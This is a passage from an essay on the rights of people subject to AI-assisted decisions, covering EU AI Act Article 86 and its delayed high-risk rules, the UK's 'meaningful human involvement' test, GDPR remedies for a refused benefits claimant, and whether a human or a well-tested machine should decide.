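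When an organisation uses a high-risk AI system to help decide about someone, Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives that person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be solely automated, so the right still applies when a caseworker approves the decision. But Article 86 does not expressly require the organisation to explain how the system reached its output, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

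Most of the claimant's protection under the Act does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Legislators postponed the rules because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

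Systems already in use may have even longer, because the rules generally apply to them only after a significant change to their design. If a supplier sold even one copy before the deadline, later copies of the same model also count as already in use. Public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but the European Union set no final date for private companies. A bank could therefore keep an unchanged credit-scoring model outside these rules indefinitely, though few lenders are likely to leave a model unchanged for long.

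Article 86 was not postponed and applies from 2 August 2026, according to the text of *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. However, it refers to "high-risk" systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A claimant could argue that the Act already lists the high-risk uses, so it is clear which systems Article 86 covers. The office could answer that no system is legally high-risk yet, or that its old software is exempt until 2030. Both readings seem arguable, and until a court chooses between them, the claimant cannot count on getting an explanation under Article 86.

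### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. Under provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 that took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

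The Act does not define the phrase much further, so reviewers need to look to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. Its guidance on AI, written for the older law, requires reviewers to take an active part rather than a token one. They should have the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation, and they should weigh all the available information, including factors the system did not use. A caseworker who spends 90 seconds on a twelve-page file would not meet this standard.

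The British test is based on what the person contributed, while the SCHUFA judgment depends on how much weight the score carried, so the two can lead to different results. A caseworker who reads every file carefully and then agrees with an accurate score has been meaningfully involved. An EU court that looked only at how often she agreed might conclude that the score had determined the outcome. The British test describes her role better, but it is harder for an outsider to apply because the office's records contain her decisions but not her reasoning.

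British law now generally permits solely automated decisions if the organisation tells people about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It keeps tighter limits on decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. A British claimant therefore has less scope than one in the EU to argue that the office should not have automated the decision on his claim.

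Awkwardly, both systems reserve the special rights for decisions that no human really made, so the claimant may have to prove that the caseworker played no meaningful part. If she gave his file just enough attention to count as involved, he loses those rights, even if the score swayed her. Article 86 was meant for people in his position, so its uncertain start is more regrettable.

### What the claimant could obtain today

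Suppose the claimant lives in an EU country, the office refused him in November 2026, and its software has been running for two years. What he can demand depends largely on how the office uses the score. He has a good argument that the score is itself a decision if caseworkers refuse 97 of every 100 people who score above 80, but a much weaker one if they refuse 60. He will not know the refusal rate unless the office, a regulator or a court reveals it.

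| Demand | If the score counts as a decision | If the caseworker really decided |
|---|---|---|
| His own data, including the score of 82 | Yes | Yes |
| Notice that the office uses a score | Yes, with information about its logic | Probably only that the office uses his data, and why; specific notice by August 2030 at the latest |
| An explanation | Yes, to the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard | Perhaps, under Article 86 |
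| Review by a person | Yes, under the law that authorises the decision | Only through the ordinary appeal |
| A chance to contest | Yes | Through the ordinary appeal |
| A decision without the score | Yes, if no law authorises the automation | No general right, though he may be able to object |

The right to object in the last row comes from Article 21 of the GDPR. If the office uses his data to carry out a public task, he can object for reasons related to his own situation, and the office must stop unless it shows compelling reasons to continue. An office that checks for false claims will probably think it has such reasons. If a law requires the office to process the data, the right does not apply.

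He should start with the ordinary appeal. He can send the bank's letter about his closed account to explain the missing statements, which may get him his rent without anyone mentioning AI. At the same time, he can ask for his data and the score, and ask what part the score played. If the office replies vaguely, he can complain to the data protection regulator. If the regulator rejects the complaint, he can go to court, and the SCHUFA judgment confirms that the court must fully review the rejection.

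This is some help, but it takes time, confidence and some knowledge of the law. Ji observes that disadvantaged people have fewer trusted guides and suffer more when things go wrong. An office that took his rights seriously would include the score and its explanation in the refusal letter, since otherwise mostly people who already know how to complain will benefit.

### A human decision or a well-tested one

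Many people think the claimant should be able to insist that a person decide. A person can listen to him, change her mind because of something nobody foresaw, and be held accountable for the result. Some also think it is disrespectful to let a machine make decisions about someone's livelihood, however accurate it is.

Aziz Huq, an American law professor, examined arguments of this kind in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and concluded that none justifies a general right to a human decision. He thought a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" would better address most worries about privacy, discrimination and fair procedure. People have treated claimants worse than decent software would. The Dutch office took away part of a student's grant because she could sew, which a computer that ignored sex would not have done.

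Suppose caseworkers on their own would wrongly refuse 100 of every 1,000 honest claimants, and a good system would wrongly refuse 40. If everyone insisted on a human decision from the start, 60 more honest people would lose their money. If people could instead ask for human review after a refusal, and half of the 40 did so and reviewers corrected half of those cases, 30 people would remain wrongly refused. Under these assumptions, letting people demand human review before a refusal becomes final makes more sense than banning the software.

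The argument for the machine depends on whether it has been tested on people like the claimant. A system that wrongly refuses 4 per cent of honest people overall might wrongly refuse 20 per cent of those with irregular hours, and he would then be worse off with it than with the caseworkers. Neither Article 22 nor Article 86 mentions a right to see test results for one's own group. If an office responds to his demand for a human by praising its software's record, it should at least have to show him the results.

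When several institutions use the same system, its errors can also affect a person at all of them. If five lenders each wrongly refuse one good borrower in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only one good borrower in 100,000 is refused by all five. If all five rely on the same score, and it is wrong about one good borrower in 25, then one good borrower in 25 cannot get a loan from any of them. Loan officers share prejudices, so their mistakes are not fully independent, but a borrower who meets an unreasonable officer can often go to someone else. This is a strong reason to let people correct a score at its source, as OQ tried to do.

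A low error rate does not qualify software to judge whether a closed bank account is a good excuse for missing statements. The office could write a rule that accepts closed accounts, and software could then apply it fairly to everyone. Until the office writes that rule, the claimant has good reason to insist that someone with the authority to accept his excuse hear it.
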